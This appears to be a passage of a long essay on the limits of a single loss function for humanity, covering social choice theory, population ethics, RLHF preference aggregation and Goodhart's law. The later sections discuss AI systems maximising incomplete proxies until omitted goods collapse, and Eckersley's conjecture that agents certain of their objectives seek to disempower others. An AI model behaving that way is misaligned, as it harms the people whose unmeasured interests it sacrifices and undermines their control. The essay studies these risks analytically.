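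John Broome suggests that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Chang's step-by-step argument resembles the puzzle of how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, which people usually take as a sign of vagueness. If Broome is right, there might be a range of acceptable weights instead of no weight at all. Suppose truth may have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4 the first country scores 6 and the second 5, and at 0.6 the scores are reversed. Raising the first country's well-being to 8.1 breaks the tie at a weight of 0.5, but it would take a much larger improvement to put that country ahead at every weight.

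On any of these accounts, no loss function is uniquely correct. But a government that chooses without a complete ranking could move from the improved first country to the second, then to the original first country, and end up with less well-being and no more truth than it started with. It could prevent this by refusing any option that is clearly worse than one it gave up earlier.

Designers of AI systems face a version of this problem when people can't say which of two outcomes is better. According to Eckersley, these people may be torn between goals, but systems usually treat their uncertainty as missing information or as a sign that the outcomes are about equally good. A system that recognised the conflict could ask for supervision or look for a clearly better option, though Eckersley admits that no way of acting in such cases is ideal.

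### Absolute priority

Another way to avoid an exchange rate is to give one goal absolute priority. If well-being comes first, truth matters only when two outcomes have exactly the same well-being, which would rarely happen. If truth comes first, a society would have to accept any amount of misery to correct one trivial mistake.

Absolute priority for well-being also breaks continuity, so no loss function can represent it if well-being varies continuously. If well-being comes only in whole points and truth is scored from 0 to 10, we could maximise 11*W* + *T*, because one more point of well-being would outweigh any difference in truth. But well-being loses its absolute priority when outcomes are uncertain. A 50 per cent chance of one more point of well-being adds 5.5 to the expected score, while a certain gain of 10 points of truth adds 10. If we replace 11 with 1,000, the certain gain in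 truth still scores higher when the chance of the extra point of well-being is below 1 per cent. To keep absolute priority under uncertainty, a society would have to compare expected well-being first and consider truth only to break ties.

### Whether a single reward is enough

AI researchers disagree about whether one number can express every goal. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising a reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty plates, remember where things go, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess.

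Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single numerical reward is not enough, because it can't represent some preferences, such as giving one goal absolute priority over another. If a designer combines the goals before training, the system may also need retraining whenever people change their minds about the weights. A system that kept a separate reward for each goal could adjust more easily. The two papers partly address different questions, because Silver and colleagues were explaining how intelligence could arise, while Vamplew and colleagues were also asking how to make a system safe and responsive to people.

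In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal is equivalent to maximising a sum of rewards exactly when it meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and one more, about how preferences carry over from one moment to the next. Completeness and continuity are among the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so people who reject either one for well-being and truth have the same reason to reject a single reward.

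Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, raise a different objection to AI systems that treat well-being as a single objective to maximise. They think that people should decide for themselves what a good life is, and that such a system could override their choices even if its designers meant well.

Suppose a society earns one point of either well-being or truth each day and wants the product of its two totals to be as high as possible. If it has 5 points of well-being and 3 of truth, another point of truth raises the product by 5 and another point of well-being raises it by 3. If the totals are reversed, the gains are too, so the daily reward for each good has to depend on the totals so far. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that a single reward based only on the current situation can't express most tasks with several objectives. Their result doesn't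 rule out a single reward that also depends on a record of the past.

Silviu Pitis showed in the same year that a similar problem arises when goals have different discount rates, meaning that their value falls at different speeds with delay. Suppose a society gives well-being and truth equal weight this year, but values well-being 10 per cent less for each year of delay and truth 1 per cent less. In today's plans, a point of truth in ten years counts about 2.6 times as much as a point of well-being in ten years. But if the society starts again with equal weights when that year arrives, it will abandon its plan. To follow the plan, it would have to remember when it began and keep changing the relative weights of well-being and truth.

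## Adding up the interests of many people, present and future

A loss function for humanity needs a rule for combining the well-being of different people, and reasonable rules disagree. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tariq would have these levels of well-being under three policies:

| Policy | Rosa | Sam | Tariq | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 144 | 4 |
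| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

Policy A has the largest sum, B the largest product and C the highest minimum. People who choose between these rules are taking sides in a moral dispute.

Utilitarians use the sum, because they think a gain matters equally whoever receives it. Moving from B to A takes three points from Tariq but gives three each to Rosa and Sam, so a utilitarian approves.

Prioritarians think a gain matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. They scale down high levels of well-being before adding, for example by taking logarithms, which ranks the policies in the same order as the product does. If they take square roots instead, A beats B by 7.0 to 6.9. Prioritarians therefore also have to decide how much priority the worse-off should get.

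Maximin is economists' term for judging outcomes by the worst-off person. It is a version of John Rawls's difference principle, which Rawls applied to goods such as income and opportunity rather than to well-being itself. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

### Arrow's theorem

These rules assume that a number means the same thing for Rosa, Sam and Tariq. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. He asked whether a society could instead derive a ranking from its members' rankings, with no information about how strongly anyone feels.

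Majority voting is the obvious candidate, but the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that it can go round in a circle. Suppose three legislators rank a hospital, a university and a railway:

| Legislator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | University | Railway |
| 2 | University | Railway | Hospital |
| 3 | Railway | Hospital | University |

The hospital beats the university, the university beats the railway, and the railway beats the hospital, each by two votes to one. As with the car buyer's preferences, no loss function can represent this circle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the legislators first vote between the hospital and the university, the hospital wins and then loses to the railway. If they start with the university and the railway, the university wins and then loses to the hospital.

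Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a procedure for combining rankings might be expected to meet:

1. Unrestricted domain: it works whatever rankings people have.
2. Social ordering: it always produces a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking agrees.
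4. Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure meets all five.

The Borda count, for example, gives a project two points for every first place and one for every second place. It always produces a ranking, but it fails independence. In the example above, all three projects get three points. If legislator 1 moves the university above the hospital, the hospital drops to two points and the railway keeps its three. The railway then ranks above the hospital, although no legislator has changed their mind about those two.

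Some of the conditions are too strict for some purposes. Arrow noted that if people care only about their own consumption, a procedure needn't handle rankings that no such person would have. A goal for all of humanity can't assume that people are so alike. Another option is to require transitivity only of strict preferences, not of ties. Allan Gibbard showed that this leads to a kind of oligarchy, in which some group decides the outcome whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any strict social preference they oppose.

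### Sen's escape

Amartya Sen avoided Arrow's impossibility result by restoring information that Arrow had excluded. He showed that the impossibility remains even if the procedure takes into account how strong each person's preferences are on that person's own scale. The procedure also needs some way to compare different people's well-being.

Suppose Tariq reports his well-being on a scale from 0 to 100 while Rosa and Sam use 0 to 10. His scores become 10, 40 and 50. Policy C now has the largest sum, 60, and A has the highest minimum, 9, so the utilitarian and the follower of maximin have swapped policies even though no one's life has changed. B still has the largest product, because all three products are ten times larger.

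The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes which comparisons make which rules possible:

| Rule | Comparisons between people that it needs |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Sizes of gains and losses |
| Maximin or leximin | Levels of well-being |
| Counting people below a poverty line | Which side of the line each person is on |
| Prioritarian sum of square roots | Levels, gains and losses, and a meaningful zero |

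Any one of the first three kinds of comparison is enough to meet versions of all of Arrow's conditions. Maximin, for instance, always gives a complete ranking and has no dictator.

In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers narrowed the choice by assuming that levels and gains in well-being can be compared between people, but that the scale has no meaningful zero. They kept Arrow's conditions, with a stronger version of Pareto, and added three more: the rule must treat everyone alike, it must ignore people whom the choice doesn't affect, and it must not always favor the preference of someone who would be best off under either option. These conditions leave only leximin and rules of a utilitarian type, apart from how they handle ties. Multiplying people's levels of well-being isn't an option, because the results depend on where zero is set, as they did for well-being and truth.

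The difficulty of comparing people's well-being depends on what well-being is. Nobody can feel another person's pleasure, so a hedonist has to rely on indirect evidence such as happiness surveys, whose scales are disputed. A desire theorist could put each person's most preferred outcome at the top of a common scale and their least preferred at the bottom. But this would treat someone who is content with cheap food and someone who is satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when both get what they want, even if the caviar costs a hundred times as much. Health and literacy are easier to compare because others can observe them, but using them to measure well-being assumes a view of what matters.

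### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Bentham told people to add up pleasures and pains but never explained why they should add. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries over what might happen to them. As Greaves sets it out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, it has three premises:

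1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so we can represent it by expected utility.
2. So does the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

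*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

where every weight *a* is positive and *b* is a constant.

To see why, suppose Rosa and Sam have utility scales from 0 to 1. Let the overall value be *r* when Rosa has 1 and Sam has 0, *s* when Sam has 1 and Rosa has 0, and 0 when both have 0. Compare a certain outcome that gives Rosa 0.5 and Sam 0.3 with a lottery that offers a 50 per cent chance of the outcome worth *r*, a 30 per cent chance of the one worth *s*, and a 20 per cent chance of the one worth 0. The lottery gives Rosa an expected utility of 0.5 and Sam 0.3, so it is exactly as good for each of them as the certain outcome. By the third premise, it is also exactly as good overall. By the first premise, the lottery's overall value is 0.5*r* + 0.3*s*, so the certain outcome must have that value too. The same reasoning works for other pairs of utilities, so the overall value can only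 be a weighted sum.

The argument doesn't require *r* and *s* to be equal. If we rewrote Sam's scale to run from 0 to 100, his weight would fall to a hundredth of its previous value and the ranking of policies would not change. To know whether the weights treat Rosa and Sam equally, we have to compare their well-being, and the premises include no such comparison. Greaves accepts that the theorem therefore supports only weighted utilitarianism. To conclude that everyone should count equally, Harsanyi also needs Sen's extra information and a principle of impartiality.

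*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but several later authors have proved the theorem correctly. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), small violations of the Pareto premise still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum.

A bigger problem is that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities and fails when they don't, as Silviu Pitis points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). Suppose a trade deal will change the price of wheat. Rosa buys bread and Sam grows wheat, so if the price falls she gains a point and he loses one, and if it rises the reverse happens. Rosa is 90 per cent sure it will fall and Sam is 90 per cent sure it will rise. Each expects to gain 0.8, so both prefer the deal to a certain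 gain of 0.1 each. But the deal's total benefit is zero whatever happens, while the certain gains add up to 0.2. They agree only because at least one of them is badly misinformed. A society that cared about collective truth would have good reason to correct their beliefs before adding up their preferences.

Another of Harsanyi's arguments avoids the Pareto premise. He imagined an observer who chooses a policy knowing they have an equal chance of turning out to be any member of the society, much like the person in Jones and Klenow's welfare measure. In the opening example, this observer would expect a well-being of 6.3 under A, 5.3 under B and 5 under C, and would choose A. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but thought people in that position should guard against the worst case, which means choosing C.

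### Fair chances

Diamond (1967) objects to Harsanyi's first premise in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on the theorem. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with a hospital that has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin. But under Harsanyi's formula, the coin toss is no better than giving the kidney straight to one of them. If the kidney is worth 1 to either patient, giving it straight to one produces a total of 1, and tossing a coin produces an expected total of ½ + ½ = 1.

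John Broome replies that we have described the outcomes in too little detail. Getting a kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it because the doctor picked you, and losing unfairly may itself be a harm. Once the descriptions include fairness, a utilitarian can count it and prefer the coin toss. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but say it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether one can do so without contradiction. The reply also risks explaining too much, since we can make almost any pattern of choices consistent by adding details to the outcomes afterwards.

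Bradley and Stefánsson also consider whether a 50% chance of a kidney might be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney were worth 1 to each patient and the chance were worth 0.6, the coin toss would total 1.2. This still adds up each person's good, but it gives up Harsanyi's second premise, that each person's good follows expected utility. They find that the most commonly defended alternatives to expected utility can't support the coin toss without rather contrived assumptions. A theory in which people care about chances for their own sake does better.

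The objection seems right about the kidney, but it is less clear how much it matters for a society's choices. Adding a term for fair procedures would make a loss function more complicated, but still possible to write.

### Whether Harsanyi's numbers measure well-being

Sen and the economist John Weymark doubted that Harsanyi had defended utilitarianism. His theorem concerns von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which we infer from how people rank lotteries, while utilitarians want to add up well-being.

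Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, because a guaranteed level of well-being is better for them than a gamble with the same average. One policy gives Rosa a well-being of 100 and Sam 0, and another gives each of them 36. A utilitarian, who adds up well-being, prefers the unequal policy, by 100 to 72. Harsanyi's equally weighted sum of utilities favors the equal policy, by 12 to 10. Adding up these utilities is therefore prioritarianism about well-being.

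Sen said his own welfare numbers came from introspection and didn't have to match anybody's choices between gambles. Harsanyi didn't see the point of this objection. He thought anyone who chose policies by adding up utilities, but refused to call them welfare, was a disguised utilitarian.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no meaning precise enough for the two sides to disagree about. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better for someone than another. But she doubts that their words determined exactly how much better, so there was no fact about whether 36 or some other number marked the right distance. Harsanyi proposed one way to make the idea precise and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that reading, and Greaves thinks nobody could coherently ask him for more.

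If she is right, utilitarians and prioritarians disagree partly about words, because they can rank every policy identically while using different scales. But people who think they can tell, without thinking about gambles, that one gain is twice as large as another have some reason to side with Sen. Either way, anyone writing a loss function has to decide how large a gain for Rosa would justify Sam's loss.

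### How many people there should be

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, but policies on climate, housing and parental leave affect who will exist and how many people there will be. If 0 is the neutral level of well-being, a world of 10 billion people at level 8 has a higher average than a world of 100 billion at level 1, but a lower total.

| World | People | Level | Total | Average |
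|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10 billion | 8 | 80 billion | 8 |
| Larger | 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion | 1 |

Anyone who maximises total well-being must prefer the larger world. Derek Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): for any population of very happy people, there is a much larger one that is better, though its members' lives are barely worth living. At a well-being level of 0.01, just over 8 trillion people would outweigh the 10 billion happy ones.

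Maximising the average avoids this but has worse implications. Suppose a society of 10 billion people at level 8 can add either 10 billion people at level 5, who would be glad to be alive, or 1 billion people at −5, whose lives would be so bad that never having lived would be better. Adding the first group would lower the average to 6.5, while adding the second would lower it only to about 6.8, so the society should add the miserable people under the average rule.

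Critical-level utilitarianism, which Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have developed, subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each person's well-being before adding. With *c* = 2, the smaller world scores 10 × (8 − 2) = 60 billion and the larger one 100 × (1 − 2) = −100 billion. But adding any life between 0 and 2 now lowers the score. Adding 100 people at level 1 lowers it by 100, while adding one person who suffers terribly, at −50, lowers it by 52, so by this formula adding the suffering person is better. The formula also needs a precise critical level, and researchers have found even the neutral point hard to locate.

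### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that every complete ranking of populations has some consequence of this kind. Eckersley restates two of his theorems. The simpler one is a cycle, and we can illustrate it with four populations:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 10 billion people at 8 |
| Q | The same 10 billion at 9, and 990 billion more at 0.5 |
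| R | 1 trillion people at 0.8 |
| S | 1 trillion people at 0.9 |

Moving from P to Q benefits everyone who already exists and adds people whose lives are worth living, so Q seems no worse than P. R has the same number of people as Q, but with complete equality and a higher total (800 billion instead of 585 billion), so R seems no worse than Q. Everyone in S is better off than everyone in R, so S is better than R. By transitivity, S is better than P.

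But many people also think that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living. If P is such a population, then P is at least as good as S, and we have contradicted ourselves. Changing the numbers won't remove the contradiction, because the theorem's condition on inequality requires only that some number of extra people is large enough for the step from Q to R. Anyone who wants a complete and transitive ranking has to reject one of these four judgements.

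Arrhenius's longer theorem, from 2000, shows that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, and another is a preference for adding tortured people. A third is that a population can be better than another of the same size despite being less equal and having lower total and average happiness. A fourth is that a population can rank above another of the same size in which everybody is happier.

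Some philosophers respond that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as Michael Huemer argued in 2008. In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and more than two dozen other philosophers and economists published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*, saying that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. Not all of them accepted the conclusion, but they agreed that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central goal.

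There is a good case for this. People are bad at imagining trillions of lives, and they may picture a life "barely worth living" as miserable, although by definition it contains more good than bad. Other options left by the theorems also look worse. For example, it is harder to believe that a society should create tortured people to avoid creating contented ones than that an enormous number of slightly good lives could outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. But a joint statement shows only that experts no longer treat the conclusion as disqualifying, and most people would still be reluctant to write it into humanity's goal.

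### Discounting the future

Even with an agreed rule for adding people up, the authors of a loss function have to decide whether well-being counts for less if it comes later. Economists usually do this with a yearly discount rate. At 1 per cent, the weight on something that happens in *t* years is

1 / 1.01ᵗ.

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today would count as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years' time. At 3 per cent, it would count as much as about 2.6 million.

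There are good reasons to discount future money: people in the future may be richer, so an extra dollar would do less for them, and a dollar invested now will grow. Neither is a reason to discount future well-being, because a headache in a hundred years is as bad for the person who has it as an equally painful headache today. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it is indefensible to discount later enjoyments simply because they are later.

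A better reason to give future interests less weight is that humanity might die out first. If the chance of extinction were 1 per cent every year, humanity would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving for 500 years, and that probability would be the weight given to interests 500 years from now. With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, the weight would be about 61 per cent. The discount rate should then follow the best estimate of the risk of extinction, and would fall if people made the world safer.

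Discounting also keeps the sums finite. A steady stream of well-being that lasts forever has an infinite total, so two such streams can't be compared by their totals. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, all the years of a steady stream after this one add up to the equivalent of 100 undiscounted years. Without discounting, the present generation might also have to give up nearly everything for the sake of vast numbers of later people. This difficulty is real, but we could address it openly by limiting how much any generation must give up under the loss function, rather than by giving almost no weight to people born in 500 years, who can't object.

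### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley argues from the population theorems that any loss function will have at least one of the implications that people find unacceptable, because it gives a complete ranking. A person can stop when they notice where an argument is leading, but a powerful AI system, or a bureaucracy that follows its rules rigidly, might carry on. He therefore opposes using definite utility functions for high-stakes decisions about lives.

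He doesn't think it would help to have the system learn its goals from people instead of having a programmer write them. If the system learns to assign a number to every outcome, the theorems apply to those numbers too. Pooling the preferences of people alive now may also implicitly settle how much future people matter, since they can't take part.

He proposes making the objective uncertain. In one version, the system leaves some pairs of populations unranked. It would have to leave at least two of the comparisons in a cycle undecided. If only the comparison between S and P were undecided, the other three would settle it by implying that S is better.

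In another version, the system gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that one population is better. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements about P, Q, R and S, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be ¼ or more, however uncertain the system is. For a cycle with *n* steps, the bound is 1/*n*.

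Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain about will almost always try to disempower others, who might get in the way, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly won't. He proves neither conjecture. An agent that is unsure what is best might still want more power so that it could act once it found out.

The best reply to Eckersley's main argument is that an uncertain system still has to act. Suppose it is 70 per cent confident in one utility function and 30 per cent confident in another, puts them on a common scale, and maximises the expected value. It then maximises 0.7*U*₁ + 0.3*U*₂, which is a definite utility function, so all the theorems apply to it. The uncertainty makes a difference only if the system follows some other rule, such as asking for supervision when no option is clearly best. But doing nothing while it waits also affects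 who will live, and the supervisors have the same conflicting intuitions. Eckersley accepts that any decision rule will sometimes violate the constraints, if only through inaction.

The theorems give a reason for caution about irreversible decisions. A person who asks for more time can reconsider a ranking that turns out to have terrible implications, but once a system has acted on the ranking, it may be too late to do so. The theorems don't show that a definite ranking is worse than the alternatives, since every way of choosing between populations has some drawback.

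### Training language models on many people's ratings

AI developers already combine the preferences of many people into one number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which they prefer. The developer fits a single reward function to all the comparisons, as if one typical person had made them, and trains the model to give answers that the function scores highly.

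Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well this serves people who disagree. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))).

The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, a person picks the better of two answers 99.3 per cent of the time if they value them at 1 and 0, but only 62 per cent of the time if they value them at 0.1 and 0. Unlike the rankings in Arrow's theorem, these choices therefore contain some information about how strongly people feel.

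A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users. At β = 5 this is about 2.53, so in the worst case users get only about 40 per cent of the average utility they could have had.

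The proof uses a case like this. Just under 20 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β = 5, the few people who almost always choose the special answer exactly balance the many who lean slightly against it, so every answer beats every other half the time. It is therefore impossible to tell from the comparisons which answer is special, even though its average utility is about 0.20, compared with about 0.08 for each of the others.

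Ordinary RLHF does worse than the bound. When developers put no limit on how far training may change the model, RLHF picks the winner of a Borda count, and as β grows its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. Developers usually require the trained model to stay close to the original, and under that constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the original model hardly ever gives, because the reward function then fits those comparisons well but misjudges the answers that the trained model can give.

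An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback meets the bound exactly, with or without the constraint. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote. In Condorcet's example, it resolves the circle by choosing the hospital, the university or the railway at random, each with a probability of one third.

These are worst cases, not measurements of real models. The analysis also assumes that a utility of 1 means the same for every user, which Arrow rejected, and it judges methods by average utility, as a utilitarian would. A method with low distortion could therefore still serve a small group badly. Newer work, including *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), also covers guarantees for groups. Daniel Halpern and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers train a collection of reward functions instead of one,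 so that if 30 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, about 30 per cent of the functions score it higher. This would preserve a record of the disagreement, much as Eckersley wanted, but the developer would still have to decide which function a given user's model should follow.

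## What happens when a proxy is optimised

A reward function fitted to people's ratings is a proxy for what those people want, just as life expectancy is a proxy for well-being. According to Goodhart's law, either proxy may become misleading once someone tries to raise it.

Imagine a government that divides 100 units of resources between health, which it measures, and knowledge, which it doesn't. The true value of the result is

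√health + √knowledge,

so each good matters more when there is less of it.

| Health | Knowledge | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The government starts with 20 units of health and 80 of knowledge, and tries to raise health as far as it can. The first 30 units make the society better off, and an official who reviewed the policy at that point would conclude that health was a good target. The next 30 cancel the whole gain. The final unit, from 99 to 100, lowers the value by 0.95, more than the first 30 units added. The early gains were therefore no evidence of what further increases in health would do.

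The government might not have seen the problem in data from other countries either. If three countries have 50, 100 and 200 units and each divides them equally between the two goods, their values are 10, 14.1 and 20. The healthier country is always better off in these data because richer countries have more of both goods. But the government is moving its existing resources from one good to the other, which none of the three countries did.

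*Correlated Proxies* (2024), a machine-learning paper, defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations that an existing pattern of behaviour produces. Optimising the proxy changes the behaviour, and the correlation may then no longer hold.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and national income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that banks had chosen as targets.

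The economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that seems to reproduce his own account, calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the original regularity may have been genuine rather than a coincidence, but dependent on the institutions of the time. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the more familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

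The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. He held that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Chicago in the early 1970s, people distrusted the voting figures despite elaborate precautions against fraud, but trusted the census figures, which had few. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the local census for political decisions.

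Campbell's law covers two kinds of damage. The number becomes less accurate, and the activity it describes gets worse.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can diverge from its goal under optimisation. They often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the measure. A ministry that gives awards to the schools with the best exam results will pick some excellent schools and some that had a lucky year. If quality and luck are independent and both follow bell curves, a school's expected lead in quality is

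lead in results × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of luck).

When the two variances are equal, a school that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. Any inexact measure exaggerates the gain in this way, but here the award still goes to schools that are better than average.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which people have observed it. The sociologist Peter Blau described an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews. An adviser who sees twelve clients a day may well help more people than one who sees six, but one who sees sixty has no time to learn what any of them can do.

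In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a government that wants pupils to know more could raise the pass rate by lowering the pass mark, but pupils wouldn't learn anything from the change. This can happen without dishonesty. A school might teach exam technique because it sincerely believes that better marks always reflect better understanding.

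Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In the 1960s, some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. He believed that many of the confessions were false. A false confession improved the police's figures, freed the burglar sooner, and ended the search for the real culprit. In a more famous example, which may never have happened, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

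### Teaching the answers in Texarkana

In an American experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons to give extra teaching to children who were behind at school. Their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test.

The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. They were right in the narrow sense that they had done what the payment formula rewarded. The test may have been a good measure before the contractors' pay depended on it, but the scores no longer showed how much the children knew. The children had spent lessons memorising answers when they could have been learning to read or calculate.

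A measure that is hard to fake can still do harm. During the Vietnam War, the US military began counting enemy bodies because earlier casualty estimates were too large to believe. It wanted a conservative, verifiable figure, but it also used the count to judge its units, which gave commanders a reason to kill more people. Donald Campbell thought this pressure contributed to the massacre of civilians at My Lai. He admitted that his evidence for the law now named after him was mostly anecdotal, and cases like these can't show how often targets fail, because people are more likely to write about failures.

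### When an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version of the health and knowledge example. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute makes the person better off, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A "robot", which stands for any AI system, receives a proxy based on only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*) and keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

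If the world eventually stops changing, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy. The lowest possible level might still be tolerable.

The main theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. The person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name if:

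1. The proxy never changes, and more of any measured attribute always raises it.
2. The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be, or rises without limit.
3. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any chosen level.
4. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The third condition typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute brings less and less benefit relative to the resources it uses. Under these conditions, the robot's method makes no difference. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the third condition fails, a robot could optimise some incomplete proxy forever without keeping utility permanently below a certain level.

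The fourth condition fails in the government's case because knowledge can't fall below 0, so the value can't fall below 10. If the value were the sum of the logarithms of health and knowledge instead of their square roots, it would have no lower bound. It would be about 7.4 at the start, 7.8 at the even split, and 0 with 99.99 units of health and 0.01 of knowledge. It would keep falling as knowledge approached zero.

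A human society may not meet the other conditions either. Voters and governments change their targets, and no single body controls everything. A health ministry may want the education budget, but the education ministry and parents will resist.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that contracts between people, like stated objectives, are incomplete, because courts can't enforce terms about things nobody can observe or verify. Rules outside the contract, such as laws and customs, fill some of the gaps. A contract to clean an office needn't forbid the cleaner to read the files on the desks, because both sides already know this is wrong.

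The model also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the measured ones. In practice, a government that cared only about health would still need medical research, so it wouldn't let all knowledge disappear, but it would have less reason to pay for history or astronomy.

Because of these differences, the theorem is a poor guide to what happens when one ministry adopts one target. It becomes more relevant the more fully a society carries out the proposal to minimise a single loss. Changes of target and rival institutions now protect goods that a target omits, and both protections would disappear if every institution tried to minimise the same permanent loss function.

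### Proxies that can't be gamed

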